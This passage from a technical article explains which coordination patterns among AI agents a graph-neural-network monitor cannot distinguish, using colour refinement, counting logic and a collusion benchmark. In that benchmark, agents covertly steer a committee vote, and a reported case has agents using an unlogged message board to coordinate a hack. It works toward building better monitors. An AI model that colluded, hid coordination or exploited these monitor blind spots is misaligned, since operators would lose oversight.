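# Which coordination patterns among AI agents a graph neural network monitor cannot tell apart

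## How a group of AI agents becomes a graph that a monitor can read

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that exchange messages while they work on a shared task, such as writing software, reviewing code or researching an open-ended question. Each agent is usually a large language model that uses tools in a loop, as Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes it. The model reads its input, runs a search or some code, reads the result and carries on. The operator, who runs the system, may want a monitor, which is a program that watches for agents that an attacker has taken over or that have started working together against the operator's wishes. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a review of how people run and supervise agent systems, found that methods for catching security problems rely mainly on graphs, which are sets of points with lines between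 them. Some of these monitors run a neural network over the graph.

The most common type of network for this job must give the same score to some pairs of graphs that differ. A simple procedure called colour refinement identifies those pairs. How much this limits a monitor depends on what the builder put into the graph.

### Collusion, and a committee of five

Collusion here means coordination among agents, hidden from their operator, toward an end the operator has not approved. Definitions vary somewhat. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing agent groups, requires a coalition of at least two agents and measures collusion by how far the outcome falls short of the operator's objective. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses the word for any undesired cooperation, including simulated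 pricing agents that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. A graph of messages would have no lines between such agents. Idowu and colleagues also warn that whether coordination is harmful or useful depends on context, and two agents that message each other constantly may be doing their jobs.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) built a test case small enough to follow by hand. A committee of five agents must choose between two options, for example in a hiring or research-funding decision, and the evidence favours one of them. The agents talk for four rounds and then vote. In each round, they take turns in a fixed order, and each writes one public message after reading all the earlier ones. From round two on, agents 2 and 4 have a private instruction to steer the group toward the wrong option without attracting notice, and they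 share a channel that neither the monitor nor the other three agents can read.

The benchmark's groups had three to eight agents, all of which ran on the open model Qwen3-14B. In 412 of 1,000 attempts, every colluder voted for the wrong option. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, which is much of why the problem is hard.

### From a message log to a graph

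In an interaction graph, the nodes are agents and the edges are the communications a monitor has recorded between them. The committee's graph has five nodes, one for each agent, with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the log shows that the second read a message the first wrote.

In round one, agent 1 speaks first and has read nothing, while agent 5 speaks last and has read four messages. This gives ten arrows, each from an earlier speaker to a later one. In round two, the early speakers read what the later ones wrote, so by the end every pair has an arrow in each direction, twenty in all. Dropping the directions and merging the duplicates leaves ten undirected edges, one between each pair of agents.

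An honest committee produces exactly the same ten edges. Agents 2 and 4 sit in this graph just as agents 1, 3 and 5 do, so whatever gives them away has to come from something other than the bare links. How much else survives is up to the builder, as a few rules applied to the same log show:

| Rule for drawing edges | What the committee becomes |
|---|---|
| Any message read, direction dropped | 10 edges; every agent has 4 neighbours |
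| Direction kept, round one only | 10 arrows; agent 1 receives none, agent 5 receives 4 |
| Direction kept, all rounds | 20 arrows; every agent sends 4 and receives 4 |
| Arrows weighted by messages read before the reader's last turn | 20 arrows; weight 4 from earlier speakers, 3 from later ones |
| Private channel logged as a separate type of edge | The 20 arrows, plus a special link between agents 2 and 4 |

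Edge directions in a single round, or edge weights over all four rounds, recover the speaking order but don't identify the colluders. The separate edge type identifies agents 2 and 4, but it needs a log of the private channel, which the monitor in this benchmark does not have. Even with that log, the link would be weak evidence of collusion, because Mohsin and Rahman also ran 600 episodes in which agents used the same sort of private channel for honest purposes.

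In a committee it is obvious who read what, but other designs leave the graph's builder more to decide. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five common ones. When a lead agent hands out subtasks and collects the results, the graph is a star. On a message bus, agents publish to topics and a router delivers each item to the subscribers, so the builder can draw an edge from publisher to subscriber or make the topic a node. With a shared store, agents write findings to a database or file that others read later, and no messages pass between them. The builder can draw an edge from writer to reader if the log records reads. If the store becomes a node instead, every agent connects to that node and the graph no longer shows who built on whose work.

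Some channels are missing from the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. If a monitor has no record of such a board, its graph has no edges for the messages sent there, and no choice of graph neural network can restore them.

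Finally, the builder chooses the features, which are the data attached to an agent or a link before the network runs. Node features might be an agent's role, its tools, or a text embedding, which is a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Edge features might be a direction, a time, or an embedding of the messages sent over the link. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses text on both nodes and edges. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds embeddings of individual words, since a malicious instruction may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise harmless answer. This step loses information too. If the builder pools the messages on a link with a function that ignores their order, the order is lost unless it can be inferred from the text.

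### One layer of message passing, by hand

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. In the message-passing kind, every node starts with a vector (a list of numbers, namely its features) and repeatedly updates it from its own vector and the unordered collection of its neighbours' vectors. One round of updates is a layer:

h_i(l+1) = COMB( h_i(l), AGG{ h_j(l) : j a neighbour of i } )

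Here h_i(l) is the vector of node i after l layers. AGG combines the neighbours' vectors into one, typically by a sum, a mean or a maximum, and COMB merges the result with the node's own vector. COMB is a small neural network, and training sets its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The "messages" in the name are numbers that the monitor computes afterwards, not what the agents wrote to each other.

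Take a lead agent L with two subagents, A and B, who talk only to L. Let each node's feature be a single number, the count of tools the agent may use: 3 for L and 1 each for A and B. Let AGG be the sum, and let COMB multiply the node's own number by ten and add what AGG returns. A real network has longer vectors and learned weights, but the arithmetic runs the same way:

- A: 10 × 1 + 3 = 13
- L: 10 × 3 + (1 + 1) = 32
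- B: 10 × 1 + 3 = 13

A and B get the same result. No other choice of AGG or COMB could have distinguished them, because both functions receive the same inputs for A as for B.

If B gets a second tool, L has 33 after one layer instead of 32, and B has 23, but A still has 13 because B is not its neighbour. The change reaches A only in the second layer, where A gets 10 × 13 + 33 = 163 instead of 162. In general, a network with k layers computes each node's value from nodes at most k steps away, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes.

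The choice of AGG also affects what the network can distinguish. If the lead agent gains a third subagent identical to the original A, the sum at the lead agent rises from 2 to 3, while the mean and the maximum both stay at 1. A network that averages therefore cannot distinguish two identical subagents from twenty at that node. For this reason, theoretical work tends to assume the sum, as *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) does.

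To score the whole group, the network pools all the node vectors of a graph into one vector, a step called a readout. With a plain sum, the original three agents give 13 + 32 + 13 = 58, and a small final network would turn that into a score. Some architectures also feed the pooled vector back to every node at each layer. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) defines its networks this way, and uses separate AGG functions for incoming and outgoing edges to preserve direction.

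### Four questions for a monitor

"Detecting collusion" can mean several different tasks, and a monitor may do well at one and badly at another.

To detect whether an agent is bad, the network scores that agent's node from its final vector, with no readout. Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues use their detectors this way. The approach works well for an agent that an attacker has hijacked, but less well for collusion, because every message a colluder writes can look fine by itself.

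To judge whether two agents are coordinating, the monitor scores them as a pair, and the network can compute that score from their final vectors. If agents 3 and 5 end up with equal vectors, then agent 2 paired with 3 gets the same score as agent 2 paired with 5, regardless of whether agent 2 has been talking to 3 or to 5.

A group of five agents contains 26 subsets of two or more that could be colluding, and a group of eight contains 247. Mohsin and Rahman avoid checking most of these subsets by scoring each agent separately and looking for the set whose average score is furthest above the average of the remaining agents. For any given size, that set is the agents with the highest scores. Because the method chooses agents only by score, it treats two agents with equal scores as interchangeable, even if only one of them has any link to the main suspect.

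Detecting whether anything is wrong in a group requires a readout and a single alarm. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, treat this as a statistical test of "nobody colludes" against "some unknown subgroup does", and point out that the test can succeed without identifying the subgroup. They know of no test that is best for every coalition size and signal strength, and doubt that one exists.

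Papers usually grade the answers by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is in practice. Mohsin and Rahman tested a detector designed by Rose and colleagues, which reads the models' internal activations and uses no graph, on committees that had not yet voted. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, but caught only 7% of the attempts when the threshold was set to allow one false alarm per hundred harmless groups. That detection rate matters much more than AUROC to an operator who has to investigate every alarm.

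### What a network can separate and what it learns

An architecture's expressive power is the range of inputs it can tell apart under some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) stress that showing a network can represent a function does not show that it can learn the function, particularly for graphs larger than those in training.

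Being able to tell graphs apart doesn't guarantee that a network will classify them accurately, so a more expressive network isn't necessarily a better monitor. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, note that plain message-passing networks can already separate every graph in widely used datasets, but their accuracy on those datasets is far from perfect. They also trained a series of increasingly expressive networks to classify graphs by the number of cycles, or closed loops of edges. Moderately expressive networks made the fewest errors on new graphs, while the most expressive ones fitted the training graphs too closely and did worse.

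A detector can also learn the wrong thing from its training data, which a theorem about graphs can't predict. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude and refused. The detector of Rose and colleagues could not tell them from real colluders (AUROC 0.46), because in its training data every agent given the instruction had colluded and no honest agent had ever received it.

Such a theorem matters to anyone who buys or builds a monitor. Suppose an honest committee and a colluding one produce graphs that the architecture cannot separate. The monitor then gives both the same score under every setting of its weights, so any threshold flags both or neither, and the operator either misses the colluders or accuses the honest group. More training examples or a bigger network of the same type will not help, so the builder has to record different data or change the architecture. A builder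 can find out whether the architecture has this problem before collecting any training examples, and a buyer can check from a description of the architecture and some sample logs, without the vendor's weights. If the architecture can separate the two graphs, some setting of the weights does so, but only tests on fresh cases will show whether the vendor's training found one.

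## Running colour refinement and proving the limit

Colour refinement sorts the nodes of a graph into classes, called colours, by comparing their neighbours, then their neighbours' neighbours, and so on. It has no weights to train. When it leaves two graphs with the same colours, no message-passing network can tell them apart, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Colour refinement is older than graph neural networks. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 1965 paper by Morgan for it. It is also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL, after a 1968 paper by Weisfeiler and Leman. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* (2026) points out that their algorithm was the stronger two-dimensional version, which colours pairs of nodes.

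### The algorithm, run on a chain of six

A colour is just a label. Two nodes share one for as long as the procedure has found no difference between them.

1. Give every node a starting colour that stands for its features. Nodes with equal features get equal colours, and if there are no features, all nodes get the same one.
2. For each node, write down its current colour and the colours of its neighbours, ignoring their order but keeping repeats.
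3. Give two nodes the same new colour if their entries from step 2 are identical, and different colours if they are not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of colours stops growing.

In symbols, with c_i(t) for the colour of node i after t rounds:

c_i(t+1) = ( c_i(t), {{ c_j(t) : j a neighbour of i }} )

The double braces mark a multiset, a collection that ignores order and keeps repeats, so {{red, red, blue}} differs from {{red, blue}}. Each new colour includes the old one, so two nodes that differ in one round differ in every later round. Colour classes can therefore split but never merge, and since a graph with n nodes has at most n classes, the splitting ends after at most n − 1 rounds.

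Take a pipeline of six agents in which each agent talks only to the ones directly before and after it. The agents have no features, so all six start white. (The table keeps a colour's name for as long as its class does not split.)

| Round | Agents 1 and 6 | Agents 2 and 5 | Agents 3 and 4 | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | white | white | 1 |
| 1 | red (one white neighbour) | blue (two white neighbours) | blue (two white neighbours) | 2 |
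| 2 | red (one blue neighbour) | green (one red, one blue) | blue (two blue neighbours) | 3 |
| 3 | red (one green neighbour) | green (one red, one blue) | blue (one green, one blue) | 3 |

The procedure reaches three classes after two rounds and stops when round 3 adds no colour. Agents 1 and 6 end up with the same colour because the chain looks the same from either end. The links alone contain nothing that could distinguish them, so their shared colour isn't a flaw in the procedure.

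### One ring or two triangles

*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) compares two graphs by running the procedure on both at once with a shared set of colour names. If one graph ever has more nodes of some colour than the other, the graphs are different. If the counts still agree when the splitting ends, the procedure cannot tell the graphs apart. They may be the same graph drawn twice, or they may be different graphs.

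*The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* gives the standard example of the second kind. Six agents form a ring where each talks to the two beside it. Six other agents form two separate triangles. All twelve start white, and after one round each is "white, with two white neighbours". The colour hasn't split, so the procedure stops with six agents of a single colour in each graph.

An operator would care a lot about this difference, because something one agent learns can travel to all the others in the ring, while the two triangles never communicate with each other. The toy network from the previous section, which multiplies a node's number by ten and adds the sum of its neighbours' numbers, gives the same result for both graphs. If every node starts at 1, every node in both graphs has 12 after one layer and 144 after two. A readout that sums the nodes then gives 864 for both.

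After t rounds, a node's colour describes a tree made up of the node, its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on for t steps, including steps that go straight back. Both graphs produce the same tree, with two branches at every point, so colour refinement cannot tell them apart. A walk around a triangle returns to its start after three steps and a walk around the ring after six, but the tree does not record which of its entries are the same agent.

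The problem can also occur within one graph. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate ring of four nodes. All seven nodes keep the same colour, so a monitor that scores agents individually gives them all the same score.

### The proof

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris and colleagues independently proved the limit. In any message-passing network, if two nodes u and v have the same colour after t rounds, they have the same vector after t layers, whether they are in the same graph or in different ones.

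The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that if it holds at one layer, it also holds at the next.

At the start, equal colours mean equal features, and equal features give equal starting vectors.

Now suppose the claim holds after t layers, and let u and v have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the update rule, u and v had the same colour after t rounds, and the multisets of their neighbours' colours were equal. We can therefore pair the neighbours of u one-to-one with neighbours of v of the same colour. By assumption, u and v have equal vectors after t layers, and so do the two nodes in each pair. AGG then receives the same multiset of vectors for u and v, so it returns the same result for both. COMB therefore receives the same two inputs for both nodes, so u and v have equal vectors after t + 1 layers.

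If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour after L rounds, their nodes can be paired so that each pair shares a colour. The two multisets of final vectors are then equal, so any readout returns the same score for both graphs.

The proof doesn't depend on what AGG and COMB compute, so it covers every setting of the weights. It does rely on three properties of the architecture: the starting vectors depend only on the features given to colour refinement, every node is updated by the same AGG and COMB, and AGG ignores the order of the neighbours. A vendor who claims that a product escapes the limit should be able to say which of these properties the product lacks.

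### Why width, attention and readout do not separate merged graphs

Longer vectors and a bigger COMB change what the functions can compute, but the functions still get identical inputs for u and v. Adding layers after the colours have stopped splitting doesn't separate u and v either.

Attention gives each neighbour its own weight, but it still cannot tell the ring from the triangles. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a graph attention network, in which each weight depends on the vectors at the two ends of the link. If u and v have equal vectors and equal multisets of neighbours' vectors, they also get equal multisets of weights, so their weighted sums are equal. In both the ring and the triangles, an agent attends to itself and two neighbours, all with the same vector, so each gets a weight of one third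 and the result is the vector they started with. Because the weights always add up to one, ten identical neighbours would give the same result, so attention cannot even count neighbours when the agents have no features.

As the proof showed, a final readout cannot separate merged graphs, and neither can feeding the pooled vector back to every node at each layer. The feedback gives COMB a third input, but as long as the colour counts of two graphs agree, their pooled vectors agree too, so the induction still holds. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* treats adding an artificial node connected to all the others as essentially equivalent to this feedback.

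Feeding back a readout helps the network compare agents from different groups, although it still cannot separate two merged graphs. An agent in a ring of six has the same colour as an agent in a ring of seven, but the network can distinguish them with a pooled sum, which gives the number of agents. According to *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026), networks of this kind can express everything in C2, a logic that describes graphs by counting, and at least one property outside it.

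### Networks that reach the bound

The result so far shows only that the network merges any graphs that colour refinement merges. A network can also merge graphs that colour refinement separates, and many networks do. Xu and colleagues showed that a network avoids this if AGG, COMB and the readout are all injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Such a network never loses a difference it has found, so with enough layers it separates every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates.

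A sum can be injective if the network first maps the vectors to suitable numbers. For example, if neighbours come in three colours and no agent has more than nine neighbours, the network can replace red by 0.1, green by 0.01 and blue by 0.001. An agent with two red neighbours and one green neighbour then gets 0.210, whose digits are the counts of red, green and blue neighbours. Xu and colleagues use the same encoding with a larger base for larger neighbourhoods.

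The node's own colour needs separate treatment. If the network just added it to the sum, a red agent with one green neighbour and a green agent with one red neighbour would both get 0.11. Xu and colleagues therefore multiply the node's own vector by 1 + ε. Their architecture, the Graph Isomorphism Network or GIN, has this layer:

h_i(l+1) = MLP( (1 + ε) · h_i(l) + sum of h_j(l) over the neighbours j of i )

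MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that does the translating. If ε is irrational, no two different combinations of own colour and neighbours' colours give the same total. In practice, GIN fitted the training graphs just as well with ε fixed at 0, and did slightly better on new ones.

Morris and colleagues reached the bound with a simpler layer. It multiplies the node's own vector by one matrix and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. They proved that suitable weights reproduce colour refinement round for round. With the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, their construction takes two layers per round.

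Their proof assumes a suitable encoding of the features, for example a vector with a separate slot for each possible label. This assumption is easy to violate. The multisets {{1, 1, 1, 1, 1}} and {{2, 3}} both add up to 5, and Xu and colleagues prove that if each number passes through a linear map with no constant term and then ReLU, the outputs have the same sum for both multisets, whatever the weights. The toy network has the same weakness because its only feature is the number of tools. A lead agent with three tools gets 10 × 3 + 5 = 35 whether it directs five subagents with one tool each or two subagents with two and three tools. Colour refinement separates these cases in the first round. A builder can fix this by giving each tool count its own slot, or by passing the counts through an MLP before the sum.

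*The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* notes that the matching network depends on the largest graph it must handle, so these proofs don't provide a single network that works for groups of every size. The construction of Xu and colleagues may need a network exponentially large in the number of nodes, while that of Morris and colleagues stays at polynomial size.

The caveat about features matters more for monitors that use text embeddings. Xu and colleagues assume that the possible features form a countable set, meaning they could be put in a numbered list. Roles and tool counts meet this condition, but arbitrary real numbers don't. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) notes that an MLP may fail to keep all inputs apart when there are infinitely many possible features. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), injective aggregation of real-valued features takes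 as many AGG functions, side by side, as the receiving node has neighbours. The upper limit holds without the countability assumption, so a monitor that uses embeddings is still subject to the limit but has a weaker guarantee of reaching it.

### What mean and maximum lose

A mean or a maximum can miss extra copies of a neighbour, as the lead agent's identical subagents showed, so neither is injective. Suppose coders have the vector (1, 0) and reviewers have (0, 1), and compare three agents with different neighbours:

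| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coder, 1 reviewer | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| 1 coder, 2 reviewers | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| 2 coders, 2 reviewers | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum separates all three agents. The mean gives the same result for one of each role as for two of each, because it keeps only the proportions. The maximum keeps only which roles occur, so it gives the same result for all three. Xu and colleagues proved that transforming the vectors beforehand cannot make a mean recover more than the proportions, or a maximum more than which kinds are present.

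*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* also measures how much accuracy is lost by averaging over neighbours instead of summing, using data that resembles an interaction graph. In its two Reddit datasets, each graph is a discussion thread, the nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. The task is to identify the type of community, and all nodes have the same feature, so a network can use only the links. With two classes, GIN, which sums, was right 92.4% of the time and the averaging networks 50.0%. With five classes, the figures were 57.5% and 20.0%. The averaging networks did no better than chance in either case. Adding each user's number of neighbours as a feature raised the averaging network's accuracy to 71.2% and 41.3%, still well below GIN's.

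On most of the other datasets the gap was small. On the IMDB graphs, where each node's input feature was its neighbour count, GIN scored 75.1% and the averaging network 73.7%, a difference well within the spread between test runs. Xu and colleagues also say that the mean is as powerful as the sum when features are diverse and rarely repeat. So averaging hurts a monitor most when it runs on links alone or on a few coarse roles, and much less when each agent has its own text embedding.

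### How many layers a monitor needs

A network with L layers can separate only what L rounds of colour refinement can separate. On the chain of six, a one-layer network that starts without features gives agents 2 and 3 the same vector, because colour refinement doesn't split them until round two. For two graphs, the relevant colour counts are therefore the ones after L rounds, which may match even if later rounds would separate the graphs.

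Some layers already use neighbour counts that colour refinement from a blank start needs a round to find. The graph convolutional network, or GCN, for example, scales each neighbour's vector by a factor that depends on how many neighbours that neighbour has. On the chain, one GCN layer is enough to separate agent 2 from agent 3. Starting the colouring from the neighbour counts instead of from white gives the right limit for such a network.

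Colour refinement needs no rounds on a graph in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and (n − 1)/2 rounds, rounded down, on a chain of n nodes. Large random graphs almost always need two. No graph of n nodes can need more than n − 1, but for a long time nobody knew whether any sizeable graph needed that many. *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement* (Kiefer and McKay, 2020) shows that some do. Kiefer and McKay generated candidate graphs with up to 64 nodes by computer and found patterns that extend to infinitely many sizes. There are graphs that take n − 1 rounds for n = 12, and for every other n from 10 upward unless dividing n by 18 leaves a remainder of 6 or 12. For every n from 10 upward, some graph takes at least n − 2 rounds.

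These graphs are rare. Of the about twelve million graphs with ten nodes, exactly 16 take nine rounds. Refinement on n nodes takes n − 1 rounds only if it starts from one colour and each round splits exactly one class into two, until every node has a different colour. If the agents start with two or more roles, it cannot take n − 1 rounds.

*A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement* (Kiefer and de Mel, 2025) lists all long-refinement graphs in which no node has more than four neighbours. Swapping links and non-links turns one long-refinement graph into another, so the list also covers the very dense ones. The classification is still open for graphs of intermediate density. The paper also proves that no two graphs with n ≥ 3 nodes each are first separated in round n − 1, which bears on verdicts about whole groups. The slowest known pairs take almost that long, at n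 minus a multiple of √n rounds.

Running colour refinement on the actual logs gives the number directly, so a builder doesn't have to plan for the worst case. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes and edges. *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs* (2026) reports stable colourings of graphs with more than 30 billion edges, so a log of a few hundred agents is not too large to process.

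If the count is high, adding layers may not help. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (Ito, Koutra and Wiens, 2025) notes two problems that limit useful depth in practice. The first is oversmoothing, where the nodes' vectors become nearly alike after many layers. The second is oversquashing, where information from a growing number of distant nodes has to fit into a vector of fixed length. A ten-layer monitor has ten rounds in theory but may gain little from the last few.

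### Directions, labels and several kinds of link

Interaction graphs usually have arrows, and often several types of link. Scheidt and Schweikardt (2024), in *Color Refinement for Relational Structures*, write the update rule for such graphs as follows:

c_i(t+1) = ( c_i(t), {{ ( λ(i,j), c_j(t) ) : j a neighbour of i }} )

Here λ(i,j) is the set of all labels on the links between i and j, each marked as outgoing or incoming. Colour refinement now counts the neighbours of i separately for each combination of colour and label set. The proof of the limit still works, except that AGG now receives pairs of a label set and a vector.

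On the committee of five, if the log covers only the first round of talk, one round of refinement gives all five agents different colours. If the log covers all four rounds, refinement never separates the agents unless the private channel appears as its own type of link. With that link type, one round of refinement separates agents 2 and 4 from the rest.

Adding arrows to the edges doesn't help colour refinement tell the ring from the triangles if the arrows all run the same way round. Each agent then has one incoming and one outgoing arrow in both graphs.

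A builder also has to check how the network combines the labels. Many architectures use one AGG for incoming arrows and another for outgoing ones, which is weaker than the rule of Scheidt and Schweikardt. Suppose one graph has two pairs of agents that answer each other, and another has four agents in a one-way ring. Every agent in both graphs has one incoming and one outgoing arrow, so a network with two separate sums gives all eight the same vector. Under the stronger rule, the first round separates the graphs, because an agent in a pair has one neighbour with arrows in both directions, while an agent in the ring has two neighbours with one arrow each. A monitor with separate sums may therefore be unable to detect whether messages get a reply, unless the builder adds "replied to" as a feature of the link.

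The same weakness affects networks that keep one sum per type of link, such as the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN). To these networks, two agents that both chat and share a file with each other can look like agents that chat with one partner and share files with another. R-GCN also divides each sum by a constant, as Navuluru and colleagues' comparison of architectures shows. If that constant is the number of neighbours of that type, the sum becomes a mean and the network loses the counts as well. The limit of such a network can be found by running the version of colour refinement that counts each direction and label separately.

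Some records involve more than two agents, such as one message sent to a group of five. Splitting that message into separate arrows loses the fact that it was a single message. Scheidt and Schweikardt's Relational Colour Refinement keeps such records whole. It colours the records instead of the agents, and compares two records by which agents they share and in which positions. It runs about as fast as ordinary colour refinement. A message-passing network on the pairwise graph doesn't gain this extra power to tell patterns apart, because its input no longer contains the group records.

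## Writing a coordination pattern in counting logic

The builder of a monitor usually starts with a description of suspicious behaviour, such as "an agent instructs three others that have all heard from a compromised one", rather than a pair of graphs to compare. Writing the description as a formula in counting logic lets the builder check whether a network could detect the pattern, without training or logs. If the formula needs only two variables, some message-passing network with a readout can tell whether any given undirected graph contains the pattern. If it seems to need a third, the builder can look for two graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart, only one of which contains the pattern. Finding such a pair proves that no message-passing network can detect the pattern.

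### Formulas with two variables

First-order logic describes a graph with a few symbols. The letters x and y stand for agents. E(x, y) means that x and y are in contact or, in a directed graph, that x sends to y. Labels become predicates, so Coder(x) means that x is a coder, and Flagged(x) means that an earlier filter marked x as suspicious. ∧ and ¬ stand for "and" and "not", and ∃y means "there is an agent y such that". Counting logic adds quantifiers such as ∃≥3 y, which means "there are at least three agents y such that". ∃=3 y means "there are exactly three" and is shorthand for "at least three and not at least four".

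For example, this formula is true of a coder with at least two flagged contacts:

Coder(x) ∧ ∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ Flagged(y) )

No quantifier introduces x, so the formula is true or false of each agent, which suits a monitor that scores agents. If quantifiers introduce all the variables in a formula, it is called a sentence and is true or false of the whole graph, which suits a monitor that raises one alarm per group.

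C2 is the set of counting formulas that use only two variables. Immerman and Lander (1990), in *Describing Graphs*, studied it along with its versions for more variables. A formula can reuse its two variables, so it can express more than one might expect. Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, compare this to reusing variables in a program. But within the scope of a quantifier that reuses x, the formula can't refer to the agent x stood for before. Counting also reduces the number of variables needed. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* gives a result by which "Every agent has at least ten contacts" takes two variables with counting quantifiers and at least eleven without them.

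Graded modal logic is the part of C2 in which every quantifier must follow a link from the current agent, as in ∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ … ). Its formulas can describe an agent's contacts, their contacts and so on, but not agents that can't be reached through these links.

### Translating patterns

Start with an agent that sends to at least three agents that each receive from a flagged agent:

∃≥3 y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( E(x, y) ∧ Flagged(x) ) )

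The inner ∃x reuses x for the flagged sender. Both quantifiers follow a link, so the formula is in graded modal logic, and the nesting is two deep, so two layers are enough. The network needs to collect from both incoming and outgoing arrows. The inner x may be the original agent, so if that agent is flagged, every agent it sends to has a flagged sender. A builder who wants a different flagged sender can require at least two flagged senders whenever the original agent is flagged, which still takes only two variables.

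"Somewhere in the system at least two agents have no contacts" becomes:

∃≥2 x ¬∃y E(x, y)

The outer quantifier ranges over the whole system without following a link, so this formula is in C2 but not in graded modal logic. A final readout can count the isolated agents. If each agent's score should depend on that count, the network has to feed the readout back to the nodes.

A relay can be long and still need only two variables. This formula is true of an agent whose information could reach a flagged agent in four steps:

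∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( E(y, x) ∧ ∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( E(y, x) ∧ Flagged(x) ) ) ) )

Each step involves only the current agent and the next one, so the two variables can alternate for any number of steps, with one layer needed per step. But the formula describes a walk, which can revisit agents. A flagged agent that exchanges messages with only one partner satisfies it, because two round trips make four steps. Alternating the variables this way doesn't express the stronger condition that all five agents are different.

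Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, give an example that shows how much counting helps. Adapted to agents, it describes a coder x for whom some other agent, not in contact with x, has at least two flagged contacts. The obvious formula has four variables: one for x, one for the other agent and two for its flagged contacts. Reusing x brings this down to three, and a counting quantifier brings it down to two:

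Coder(x) ∧ ∃y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ ¬(x = y) ∧ ∃≥2 x ( E(y, x) ∧ Flagged(x) ) )

Now take three agents that are all in contact with each other:

∃x ∃y ∃z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(x, z) )

Reusing a variable fails here because the formula has to check the third agent against both of the others. The ring of six and the two triangles prove that no shorter formula exists, because the pattern is present in only one of them and colour refinement cannot tell them apart. The same two graphs also rule out a shorter formula for the go-between pattern, "two agents who are not in contact share a contact", which is true in the ring and false in the triangles.

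To describe a triangle, graded modal logic needs only a way to refer back to an earlier agent. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, add an operator that names the current agent. The formula "name this agent x, take three steps and arrive at x" is then true of exactly the agents in a triangle.

| Pattern | Variables | What a network needs |
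|---|---|---|
| Sends to three agents that each receive from a flagged agent | 2, following links | 2 layers, sums over both arrow directions |
| Two agents somewhere have no contacts | 2 | 1 layer and a final readout |
| Can reach a flagged agent in four steps | 2, following links | 4 layers |
| A coder, and an agent not in contact with it that has two flagged contacts | 2 | 2 layers and a readout fed back to the nodes |
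| Three agents all in contact | 3 | More than message passing |
| Two agents not in contact share a contact | 3 | More than message passing |

On directed graphs, counting variables can overstate what a network can detect. The pattern "sends to an agent that sends back" needs only the variables x and y, but a network that sums over incoming and outgoing arrows separately can fail to detect it, as in the earlier example of the one-way ring of four.

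The count can also be too pessimistic, because it covers all possible graphs and an operator may run only a few kinds. Cai and colleagues give a C2 sentence that, applied to agents, means there are exactly five agents and exactly one of them has at least four contacts who each have exactly two contacts. The only graph that fits is a lead agent with four subagents who talk to each other in pairs, and it contains two triangles. So if a system is known to take either this shape or a plain star, a monitor can detect the triangles by counting contacts, even though no message-passing network detects triangles in general.

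### Why two variables match colour refinement

Immerman and Lander, and Cai and colleagues, proved that colour refinement cannot tell two graphs apart exactly when the same C2 sentences are true of both. The idea is that a colour and a formula contain the same information.

To get from a colour to a formula, go back to the chain of six. An agent turns red in round one if it has exactly one contact, which is the formula ∃=1 y E(x, y). It turns green in round two if it has two contacts and exactly one of them is red. Putting the formula for red inside the formula for green gives:

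∃=2 y E(x, y) ∧ ∃=1 y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃=1 x E(y, x) )

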